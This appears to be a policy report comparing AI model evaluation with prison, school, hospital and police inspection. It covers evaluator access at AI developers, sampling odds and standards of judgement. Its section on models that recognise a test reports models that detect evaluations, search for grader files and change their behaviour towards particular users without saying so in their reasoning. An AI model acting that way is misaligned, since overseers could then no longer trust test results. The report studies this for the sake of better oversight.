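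Apollo Research suggests that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used. The developer could make an exception if it showed that an evaluation didn't need that access or that an alternative would work as well. This rule is better than a fixed list of layers of access, which would soon be out of date. But a developer that examines its own models superficially would have to give outsiders only enough access to do the same.

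### What Anthropic gave METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

For a review in 2025, Anthropic showed unredacted internal documents to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It also answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement that goes much further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

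According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team's internal tools are roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The report adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic has therefore more or less adopted the parity rule.

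Inspectors who can see evidence may still be unable to publish it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's team of six is also small. The inspection of Isle of Wight prison used more than three times as many people, although they stayed only for days and METR's team has longer. Anthropic has brought in other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

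### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

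Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They work under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". For the first stage, OpenAI has promised them access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring systems, as well as conversations with researchers.

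METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that one run. Goodfire, which specialises in looking inside models, will mostly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), who sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. That seems fair, because a team that reports mainly to the company's own engineers isn't doing much inspecting, though its work may well make the models safer.

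The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks on site from early December. They will see the raw chains of thought of a handful of models, at least one of which is internal-only, along with selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents that set out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce. The team can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

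### Does that meet the pledge?

AI assessors' own accounts suggest that they do not get the same access as employees. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access to OpenAI, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could see the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. His firing may have biased him, but he knew how OpenAI dealt with evaluators because he had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

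OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed to plan a second assessment for early 2027, with broader access. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is doing this at all, since nobody forced it to, but should still make clear that it falls short of the pledge. The second assessment will be a good test of whether OpenAI intends to go further than the pilot.

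### People or documents?

Von Arx's complaint about employees is the most serious. She thinks interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can only ask for documents they know exist, and the people most likely to mention a document are those who have worked with it.

Prison inspectors have the same experience. At Isle of Wight prison, they could have read the drug-test results in an office, but they had to survey prisoners to learn that most thought drugs were easy to get. A team with only the test results would have had less reason to look at the windows and the gate.

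The rules for Apollo Research's interviews at OpenAI are therefore a weakness. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. But an engineer who thinks her manager hid a test result is unlikely to want her name on such a request. By law, a care worker in the same position can talk to a CQC inspector in private. Anthropic's practice of encouraging staff to talk to METR is better, although it doesn't give them a right to do so.

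Staff can't tell an evaluator everything either. A training run may produce more transcripts than anyone at the company has read, and engineers can be sincerely wrong about what their model does. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators probably need to talk to staff first to learn where to look, then use logs and experiments to check what staff told them.

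### Access that the developer can take back

The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

In his pledge, Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. But a national bank in the United States cannot end the arrangement. Federal law lets examiners thoroughly examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. METR can't question Anthropic's engineers under oath, and Anthropic could in principle end METR's access by asking for its laptops back.

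Gyges is right that this is a poor match for banking, but revocable access can still be useful. A developer that expelled its evaluators would have to explain why, much as Azerbaijan did. The terms at OpenAI make this pressure easier to apply, because Transluce can publicly report what it asked for, what the company declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research insisted on a similar right to describe the limits of its work. The UN subcommittee has roughly the same powers when a state refuses it entry. Such powers work best on a company that cares about its reputation, and least well in a crisis, when the evidence inside may damage that reputation more than expelling the evaluators would.

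A state can leave OPCAT, but its withdrawal takes effect only after a year, and visits can continue in the meantime. A developer could strengthen an access agreement by including the same notice period. This would be a small burden for a company that intends to keep its promise.

### Trade secrets

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some information. Anthropic says that information about computing and training, for example, is commercially sensitive, and argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors. A rival that learned how a model was trained might save months of work. The risk of information reaching a rival is greater when the same evaluator works for several developers, and METR now has people assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that internal teams know their systems deeply, so outside assessment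 can complement their work but not replace it.

Apollo Research proposes that an independent evaluator review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This would make a developer's claim more credible without revealing its secrets, but the public would have to trust the evaluator, as it does with bank examiners.

Inside METR, only the researchers who work on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR has six levels of confidentiality, and new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff that a meeting name on a room-booking screen can reveal a secret.

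A public inspectorate might be better placed to keep secrets than a private evaluator. An American federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job, while a private evaluator who discloses them has broken a contract. Developers' concern about secrecy is therefore a good argument for careful rules, and perhaps for official inspectors, but a weak one for keeping evaluators out.

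### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and every outsider with access gives thieves another possible way in. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a large amount of credit running public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

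The obvious precaution is never to hand over a copy of the model's weights. Evaluators can study a model's internals on the developer's machines, or in what Apollo Research calls "protected and isolated evaluation environments". Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats involved in doing this work remotely and the technical safeguards against them. For most purposes, evaluators need to run experiments on the weights and take away the results, which they can do in a secure room.

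A developer may be able to watch an evaluator who works in its secure room. If the developer learns the test questions, it can train its next model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue for protecting both sides, because evaluators also have secrets, including the tests they hold back. Prison inspectors deal with a simpler version of this problem by giving prisoners sealable envelopes for their questionnaires. An AI evaluator working on a company laptop needs similar protection, but whether they get it currently depends largely on what the company agrees to.

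### American law and foreign companies

Private healthcare shows that the state can inspect private companies if it can make entry a condition of doing business. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the Constitution makes this slightly harder. In 1978 the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business who had turned away a workplace safety inspector. It held that inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception, but in 2015 the Court counted only four: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. AI probably wouldn't qualify, because it has no such history. An American AI inspectorate could still work with warrants, and Congress could try to make access a condition of a licence, as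 it does with examinations for national banks.

A British inspectorate could send people to Google DeepMind's London offices, but it would have no right to enter a building in San Francisco. The US Food and Drug Administration has the same problem in India and China, where it can't force drug factories to let its inspectors in. But since 2012, American law has treated a drug as unfit for sale if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so the agency can stop it at the border. A government could likewise make inspection a condition of selling an AI model to its citizens, and the European Union's new powers already partly do this.

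The strength of a threat to block sales depends on how much the developer needs the market. A developer might give up British customers rather than admit British inspectors, but it would find the American or European market much harder to abandon. If a foreign company lets anyone download its weights for free, there is no sale to block, and copies already on people's computers would stay there. Inspectors could still download the full weights and test the model themselves, but they would have no access to the training records or the people who made it.

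## Does a visit show normal practice?

Inspectors who gain access may still not see an ordinary day. Staff can repaint a wing, call in extra nurses or rehearse their answers, and even those who don't prepare tend to take more care when watched. Inspectorates respond by giving little warning and by collecting evidence about the months before the visit. AI evaluators can use both methods, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

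### How much warning each inspectorate gives

Prison inspectors give the least notice. Almost all their inspections are unannounced, and HM Inspectorate of Prisons keeps the timing unpredictable. The advance party looks round the whole prison soon after it arrives, but most of the team comes a week later, when staff have had several days to tidy up. The first two days are therefore the best chance to see the prison as it usually is. The inspectorate announces some visits, including short reviews of a prison's progress, typically 8 to 12 months after an inspection.

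Schools normally get about a day's notice. The lead inspector usually telephones between 9.30 and 10 on a Monday morning, according to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), and a full inspection normally lasts two days. A head teacher who has heard nothing by 10 can therefore usually expect no inspection that week. However, after a holiday the call may come on a Tuesday, and for a visit without notice the inspector rings about 15 minutes before arriving.

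How much notice the CQC gives depends on the service. Under its guidance in 2024, it would not announce the day of a visit, so that inspectors could observe normal practice, but it would give some providers short notice, usually 48 hours. An inspector might ring a small care home just to check that somebody would be in. In at least one sector, the CQC usually announced its visits at least two weeks ahead to avoid disrupting care.

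Police forces may know the month of their inspection well ahead. North Yorkshire Police's *NYP HMICFRS Update October 2025* (2025) listed the force's main inspection as due in November and noted that inspectors had done their custody fieldwork in September. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, can give more warning because it gathers evidence throughout a two-year cycle, as Police Professional's *HMICFRS updates PEEL inspection programme* explains. It also checks a sample of crime files in all 43 forces, according to HMICFRS's *Policing inspection programme and framework 2025–29* (2025). A force would find it much harder to rewrite a year of crime records in a month than to tidy up a police station.

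Surprising an AI developer is difficult because evaluators usually need its help to set up their access. The developer then knows when the test will happen and which version of the model it will hand over. Evaluators can avoid this by opening an ordinary customer account under another name, but they can then test only the released product. An embedded evaluator could in principle check the company's logs at any time without telling anyone, so an access agreement should allow that.

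### Evidence from before the visit

Prison inspectors check what staff tell them against other evidence. If a governor says that officers answer cell bells promptly at night, inspectors can compare that with prisoners' survey answers, look for a pattern in the complaints forms, and listen for bells on their night visit.

Researchers compare the survey results with those from similar prisons and from the same prison's previous inspection, and test whether the differences are statistically significant. Staff have seven days to complete a separate, anonymous online survey. Inspectors interview individual prisoners where officers can't hear them, and have a procedure for dealing with reprisals. When they use figures to show a pattern, they look for at least six months of data where possible. They don't always require several sources, because some incidents are serious enough to count on their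 own.

The survey and the records are valuable because they cover the time before anyone knew about the visit. Officers can behave better once they know about it, but they can't change what prisoners remember from earlier. Prisoners may bear grudges and officers may falsify the logs they write, but the two are unlikely to produce the same false account.

A developer's transcripts and employees give AI evaluators good equivalents for most of this. Evaluators can also ask a model how it behaves when nobody is testing it, but they would be unwise to treat its answer as a witness statement, because the answer is also test output.

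### Two studies of inspected hospitals

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial comparing surprise inspections with announced ones. Twenty-three of Denmark's 30 public hospitals took part between August 2014 and March 2015. The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take up the two days before. The inspectors came on those two days at 11 hospitals, and about three months earlier at the other 12, which were chosen at random.

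Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked the hospitals against 113 indicators and made 16,202 usable measurements. They found a shortcoming in 4.0% of measurements on the surprise visits and 3.5% on the announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points more shortcomings on surprise visits to 1.3 points fewer. The researchers had expected surprise to double the rate from 5% to 10%, and the result is hard to reconcile with an effect that large.

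The Danish trial is, however, weak evidence about inspections that can lead to a manager losing their job. The researchers had agreed that the findings would stay private and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers who expected a visit had little reason to prepare for it. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen to do nothing. They also cite an Australian pilot study in which short notice seemed likely to make more organisations fail.

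The stakes are higher in the United States, where a hospital that does badly in an inspection by the Joint Commission can lose its accreditation. The Commission inspects the hospitals it accredits without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. The admissions were at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, and the patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

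Of the patients admitted while inspectors were in the building, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths over the five years. The researchers then shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

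The study found no significant change in infections or the other safety measures it examined, even though inspectors look closely at some of them. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the drop in deaths disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not observe what doctors and nurses did differently.

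The Danish and American results can both be right. In Denmark, inspectors were on the ward for every measurement, whether or not the hospital had notice of the visit. If staff take more care in front of inspectors, they would have done so in both groups of hospitals, and the trial could not have detected it. The American study compared weeks with and without inspectors, but because every visit was a surprise, it can't show what difference notice makes.

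The American result suggests that an unannounced visit stops people from preparing for inspectors but not from reacting to them. Hospital staff know when an inspection is under way, and many hospitals train them in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth. The effect on deaths was small, but deaths are hard to change in a week, whereas a prison officer who sometimes hits prisoners can stop until the inspectors leave.

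Inspectorates want the prospect of a visit to change behaviour to some extent. Inspected bodies told the National Audit Office that knowing an inspector could visit had a profound effect on how people behaved, and managers often try to meet the prison inspectorate's standards before anyone comes to check. This reaction becomes a problem when people can tell exactly when the checking starts and stops.

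### The odds of catching a rare practice

Suppose that officers mistreat a prisoner on 5% of days, and that inspectors who are present on such a day always notice. The chance that ten days all pass without mistreatment is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so inspectors who visit for ten days at a random time have about a 40% chance of detecting it. A two-day visit, the usual length for a school, would give them about a 10% chance. They would need to stay for 59 days to have a 95% chance.

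This calculation assumes that a bad day today makes a bad day tomorrow neither more nor less likely. Mistreatment often clusters, for instance when one violent officer is on shift. If a year's 18 bad days all came in a single run, a ten-day visit would have only about a 7% chance of including any of them. Ten one-day visits scattered at random over the year would still have about a 40% chance, so an inspectorate that worries about clusters should make more visits and keep them shorter.

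It also assumes that officers carry on as usual. If they hide the mistreatment on nine bad days out of ten, the chance of catching it in ten days falls to about 5%. If they can always hide it, the chance is zero however long the inspectors stay. Records help a great deal, because on the same assumptions an honest log of the previous 180 days has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing no cases.

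### Choosing where to look

Inspectorates can't inspect everything, so most send people where they expect problems. Prison inspectors consider earlier grades, safety data, letters from prisoners, changes of governor and the age of the buildings. The National Audit Office found that inspectorates had moved towards such targeting as their budgets shrank. It also repeated a lesson from the scandal over poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, that organisations should not be ignored because they have never raised concerns.

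The CQC used a more mathematical method, called Intelligent Monitoring. It scored each hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and reports from whistleblowers. Each indicator got 0, 1 or 2 points for risk. The CQC added up the points, expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible score and sorted the trusts into six bands.

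Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the ratings inspectors later gave in 103 inspections. They counted the top three bands as high risk and the two lower ratings, "requires improvement" and "inadequate", as poor performance. The scores classified trusts correctly 47.6% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of the 50 high-risk cases (78%) and in 43 of the 53 low-risk ones (81%). Of the 13 trusts rated inadequate, only six had been in the highest-risk band.

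The inspectors' ratings could be wrong too, so the study shows only that the two methods disagreed. That was still a problem for the CQC, which planned to use the indicators to decide where to inspect. It later replaced the system with one that drew on its own evaluation of the indicators, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*.

Griffiths and colleagues could run this test only because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust, whatever its score. If it had visited only the high-risk trusts, nobody would have learned about the 43 poor performers in the low-risk group. Any inspectorate that targets by risk should therefore still make some random visits, partly to check whether its targeting works.

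An AI inspectorate could visit every frontier developer, so the hard part would be choosing what to examine within each company. Evaluators could use automated monitors and the company's own incident reports to look for problems, but they should also read a random sample of transcripts. Even the NHS's rich data did not identify the worst hospitals, so evaluators should be cautious about relying on a developer's data to identify its worst transcripts.

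### Years between visits, months between models

Inspections are often years apart. Ofsted visits most schools roughly every four years. Police forces get a full assessment every two years, and HMICFRS is moving from inspecting each force's custody suites every six years to every four. Prisons usually go two or three years between inspections. According to the Daily Express (2025), care homes had no inspection timetable in December 2025, when the CQC was consulting on routine inspections every three to five years. The campaign group Care Rights UK warned that this could leave significant gaps.

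These intervals are tolerable because schools change slowly, so parents can still learn something from a two-year-old report. AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least four more versions, from 5.1 to 5.5, within about a year. At that rate, an inspector on Ofsted's cycle would see about one version in 20. Even the annual audit in the Illinois law would miss most of them.

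A fixed calendar is probably the wrong approach. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing when something happens that could raise the risk:

- a model beats the previous best on tests of general ability;
- the developer changes the system around the model, for example by adding web search or letting customers train it further;
- somebody outside the company finds a new way to get more out of it.

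This is closer to how HMICFRS collects evidence than to a school inspection. Assessors need to be in place before the trigger comes, because outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a model before its release, and sometimes no time at all. Somebody also has to tell them when the trigger has come. If only the developer knows that a model in training has beaten the previous best, the schedule depends on the developer's honesty.

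### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being evaluated, just as hospital staff notice inspectors. In 2025, evaluators ran what they admitted was a "somewhat clumsy" test of whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views. The model replied that it suspected a test and would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening", according to Fortune (2025).

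Some cars, which are much simpler than AI models, have also behaved differently under test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and to pollute far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas AI models seem to learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Models' awareness that they are being tested also seems to be becoming more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports signs of it in 1–2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6% with experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned about what "the grader" wanted and searched the computer for files with names like "grader.py". The two figures come from different kinds of model, so they don't measure a steady trend. They matter because Apollo Research's experiment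 with o3 showed that such reasoning can change how a model behaves.

Evaluators also reveal that they are running a test when they fake the start of a conversation. For instance, to see how a model continues after misbehaving, they may write the misbehaviour themselves and present it as the model's earlier words. When UK AISI planted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's preferences and asked about it, the model detected the planted text in 9–35% of cases and never reported tampering where there was none.

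A model may also respond to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026). They invented or collected 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude the same tasks under each identity, such as saying how confident it was that it would stick to a decision in an ethical dilemma.

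The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some names had a much bigger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. In a follow-up test of her name on 24 models from six families, reported confidence fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

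This is evidence that models react to particular people, not that they detect tests. The researchers mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they judged things, and in pilot runs they saw no effect on more clear-cut tasks, such as deciding whether a transcript showed cheating. Still, a well-known evaluator who logs in under their own name may see different behaviour from what other users see. A false name would only partly solve this because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, tests that use invented people and companies may miss behaviour that a model shows only towards real and powerful ones.

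Most worryingly, the latest GPT and Claude models changed their behaviour in the runs with Askell's name but mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their reasoning traces. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The older models GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 64% and 30% of theirs. IAPS wants policymakers to set minimum standards that keep models' reasoning readable. That would help, but readable reasoning is of limited use if it leaves out what changed the answer. Evaluators will also need other evidence, such as the activations in which Anthropic found suspicions that Mythos Preview had not written down.

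### Real use or staged tests

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators can't rely on test environments alone. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that evaluators should "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Investigators caught Volkswagen in a similar way, by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

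Another reason to look at real use is that people don't talk the way test questions are written. UK AISI asked 17 text models, in many different ways, whether they were human or AI. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. UK AISI concludes that a narrow set of artificial questions gives a misleading picture. This would be true even of a model that didn't suspect it was being tested.

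Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the August study, isn't convinced by random sampling because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". His objection is strongest when the harm is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including a case, and evaluators would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. By the time there are that many to sample, the model has been in use for some time, and the people in those conversations may not want strangers to read them. Evaluators running a staged test can create the dangerous situation on the first day.

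Chiodo is right about ordinary conduct and Steinhardt is right about rare disasters, so an inspectorate would need both methods. Records of internal deployment are a good place to combine them, because they often exist before a model's release. Evaluators could read a random sample of those records, look for situations where the model came close to breaking a rule, and rebuild those situations as tests using real files and requests. They could then compare the model's behaviour in the copy with its behaviour in the original. If it behaves much better in the copy, it has probably recognised the test.

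Apollo Research proposes examining the training run itself for anything that might have taught a model to deceive. Spotting deception takes different skills from building a product, and a specialist team could spread the cost of acquiring them over several companies. Apollo says this cost-sharing works only if such reviews become normal across the industry. It has an interest in selling them, but the evidence would be hard to stage, because a model's good behavior during an evaluation can't change what its developer rewarded in training months earlier.

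## What standards do inspectors judge by?

Inspectors who have good evidence still need a standard to judge it against. Prison inspectors write their own criteria from human rights norms, while school, police and health inspectors use criteria closer to government policy. With either kind of criteria, two inspectors can disagree about the same evidence, and researchers have measured how often they do. AI assessors have no agreed criteria yet, and there are too few developers to measure consistency in the same way.

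### Expectations

HM Inspectorate of Prisons (HMI Prisons) began using the sixth edition of its criteria for men's prisons, *Expectations* (2023), in October 2023. Each Expectation describes an outcome for prisoners. HMI Prisons' *Expectations* (2014), an edition for women's prisons, ties each outcome to a human rights standard and adds indicators, the evidence that would normally suggest a prison has achieved the outcome.

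HMI Prisons sets its own criteria "to ensure transparency and independence", according to its *Annual report 2018–19*. Some of the prison service's rules, which it could have used instead, are less demanding. The Prison Rules 1999 entitle prisoners to time in the open air once a day, weather permitting, for as long as is reasonable in the circumstances. The United Nations' minimum rules call for at least an hour, and the inspectorate also expects an hour in segregation units. A governor who let segregated prisoners out for 30 minutes a day could obey the Prison Rules and still get a critical report.

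The Prison Reform Trust, a charity, thinks the criteria matter even more because England has no modern law setting out how prisons must treat people. *PRT responds to HM Inspectorate's consultation on expectations for male prisoners* (2017) called them perhaps the most important protection of prisoners' basic rights. The Trust worried that governors would read a new edition as something to aspire to, not as a minimum. It also warned inspectors not to let comments on a prison's leadership weaken their judgement of how the prison treats people. This is sensible, because an energetic new governor with good plans may still be running a violent prison.

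### From an Expectation to a grade

Under Expectation 11, officers should use force only as a last resort and never as a punishment, and any force should be legitimate, necessary, proportionate and closely supervised. HMI Prisons lists 11 indicators. For example, staff have up-to-date training in calming people down, a senior manager reviews every use of batons or incapacitant spray, someone explains to the prisoner afterwards why officers used force, and the prison keeps the video. The inspectorate adds that a prison may meet the Expectation in other ways.

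Suppose inspectors watch footage of 20 incidents at a prison. In 14, officers try to talk the prisoner down first. In the other six, they go straight to restraint, and in two of those the written report describes a threat that the footage doesn't show. Managers have reviewed only three of the 20. The training records are perfect, but the inspectors would still conclude that the prison is not meeting Expectation 11, because they judge by outcomes.

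They then weigh this finding alongside everything else under the safety test, such as violence between prisoners and care for people at risk of suicide. A prison gets a 4 if inspectors find no significant area in which prisoners are doing badly, and a 3 if they find a small number. It gets a 2 if there are many such areas, or if the problems are in the areas that matter most to prisoners' well-being. A 1 means prisoners are suffering serious harm and the prison must act immediately.

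Inspectors have no formula for turning 11 indicators into a grade. They have to decide whether six bad restraints are an isolated weakness or a problem in one of the areas that matter most, and that judgment could make the difference between a 3 and a 2.

### Standards closer to government policy

Ofsted's criteria for schools draw on the national curriculum and the government's guidance on child protection. They have also reflected ministers' preferences. In its 2019 handbook, Ofsted asked inspectors to take account of the government's ambition that, by 2025, 90% of pupils would begin courses in the English Baccalaureate, a set of academic subjects. A head teacher who thought some pupils would do better with more art or engineering had to explain this to an inspector. In November 2025 a different government said it would drop the English Baccalaureate measure.

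Police inspectors ask how effective, efficient and legitimate each force is. Many of their judgements are broad, but they check crime recording against the Home Office's detailed counting rules.

The CQC asks whether every health and care service is safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well led. It answers each of these five key questions with one of four ratings, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". Services must also comply with separate legal regulations. The CQC's *Queen Alexandra Hospital* (2025) reports a March 2025 assessment that found a service at the Portsmouth hospital in breach of the regulation on staffing because of shortcomings in training. The CQC still rated the service "good" for safety, with 69 points out of 100.

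The CQC marks eight safety topics from 1 to 4 and adds up the marks, so a score of 69% means 22 out of a possible 32, such as six 3s and two 2s. Anything from 63% to 87% counts as "good", so decent marks elsewhere can make up for a weakness that breaks the law. A prison inspector might also have decided that the weakness was minor, but would have had to judge that directly instead of relying on a total.

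If inspection criteria are close to government policy, a head teacher doesn't have to satisfy an inspector and a minister who want different things, and a minister is more likely to act on a report that uses the ministry's own standards. But an inspectorate that uses the ministry's standards will find it harder to say that those standards are wrong.

### When two inspectors visit the same school

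A standard is reliable if different inspectors reach the same judgement from the same evidence, and valid if that judgement is right. Reliability is easier to test, but it doesn't guarantee validity, because two inspectors can agree and both be wrong.

In 2015–16 Ofsted sent pairs of inspectors to schools rated "good" at their last inspection. Both inspectors visited on the same day but were told to work separately. At the end of the day, each decided whether the school was still good, might now be outstanding, or needed a closer look to confirm it was good. Either of the last two would convert the one-day visit into a full inspection. Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) reports that the pairs agreed in 22 of 24 schools, or 92%.

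In one of the other two schools, both inspectors listened to the same leaders in the same room. The first thought the leadership was strong enough for the school to be outstanding, while the second couldn't tell whether the school was still good. The full inspection found that it was good.

Agreement in 22 cases out of 24 can be weak evidence, because inspectors who pass nearly every school will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that two inspectors each pass 90% of schools, choosing them at random. They will both pass a given school 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so on average they will agree on 82% of schools.

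A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the inspectors achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 when inspectors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In the illustration, κ = (0.917 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.54. Ofsted took 0.7 as a sign of high agreement, so inspectors who passed 90% of schools would have fallen below that level despite agreeing 92% of the time.

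The real inspectors did better because they were much less inclined to pass every school. Eleven of the 24 visits became full inspections, and given how often inspectors made each decision, they would have agreed by chance in only about 45% of schools. Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa, which treats some disagreements as worse than others, of 0.795.

The small sample is a bigger problem. With agreement on 22 of 24 visits, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. Ofsted had wanted about 80 schools and arranged 54 visits, but head teachers opted out, regional offices ran short of inspectors and some schools turned out to be too large. Only 26 visits went ahead, and Ofsted excluded two of those.

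The test also made it fairly easy for inspectors to agree. All the schools were medium-sized primaries, all the inspectors were permanent staff, and both members of each pair attended the same opening meeting with the head. At one school, an independent observer heard the two inspectors discuss converting the visit before each had made a separate decision. Ofsted warned against applying the result to its other inspections.

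### Harsher and more lenient inspectors

Another way to test consistency is to compare inspectors across thousands of ordinary inspections. *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, 2023) did this with inspections in England from 2011 to 2019. Some inspectors were permanent civil servants, known as His (then Her) Majesty's Inspectors. Others were freelancers whom Ofsted paid by the day, and many of them also worked in schools.

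*FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (2023) reports that permanent inspectors gave one of the two lowest grades in 44% of the primary inspections they led, compared with 32% for freelance inspectors. Women gave one of these grades in 36.4% of primary inspections and men in 33.1%. In secondary schools, there was no clear difference between men and women. An inspector's experience made no detectable difference.

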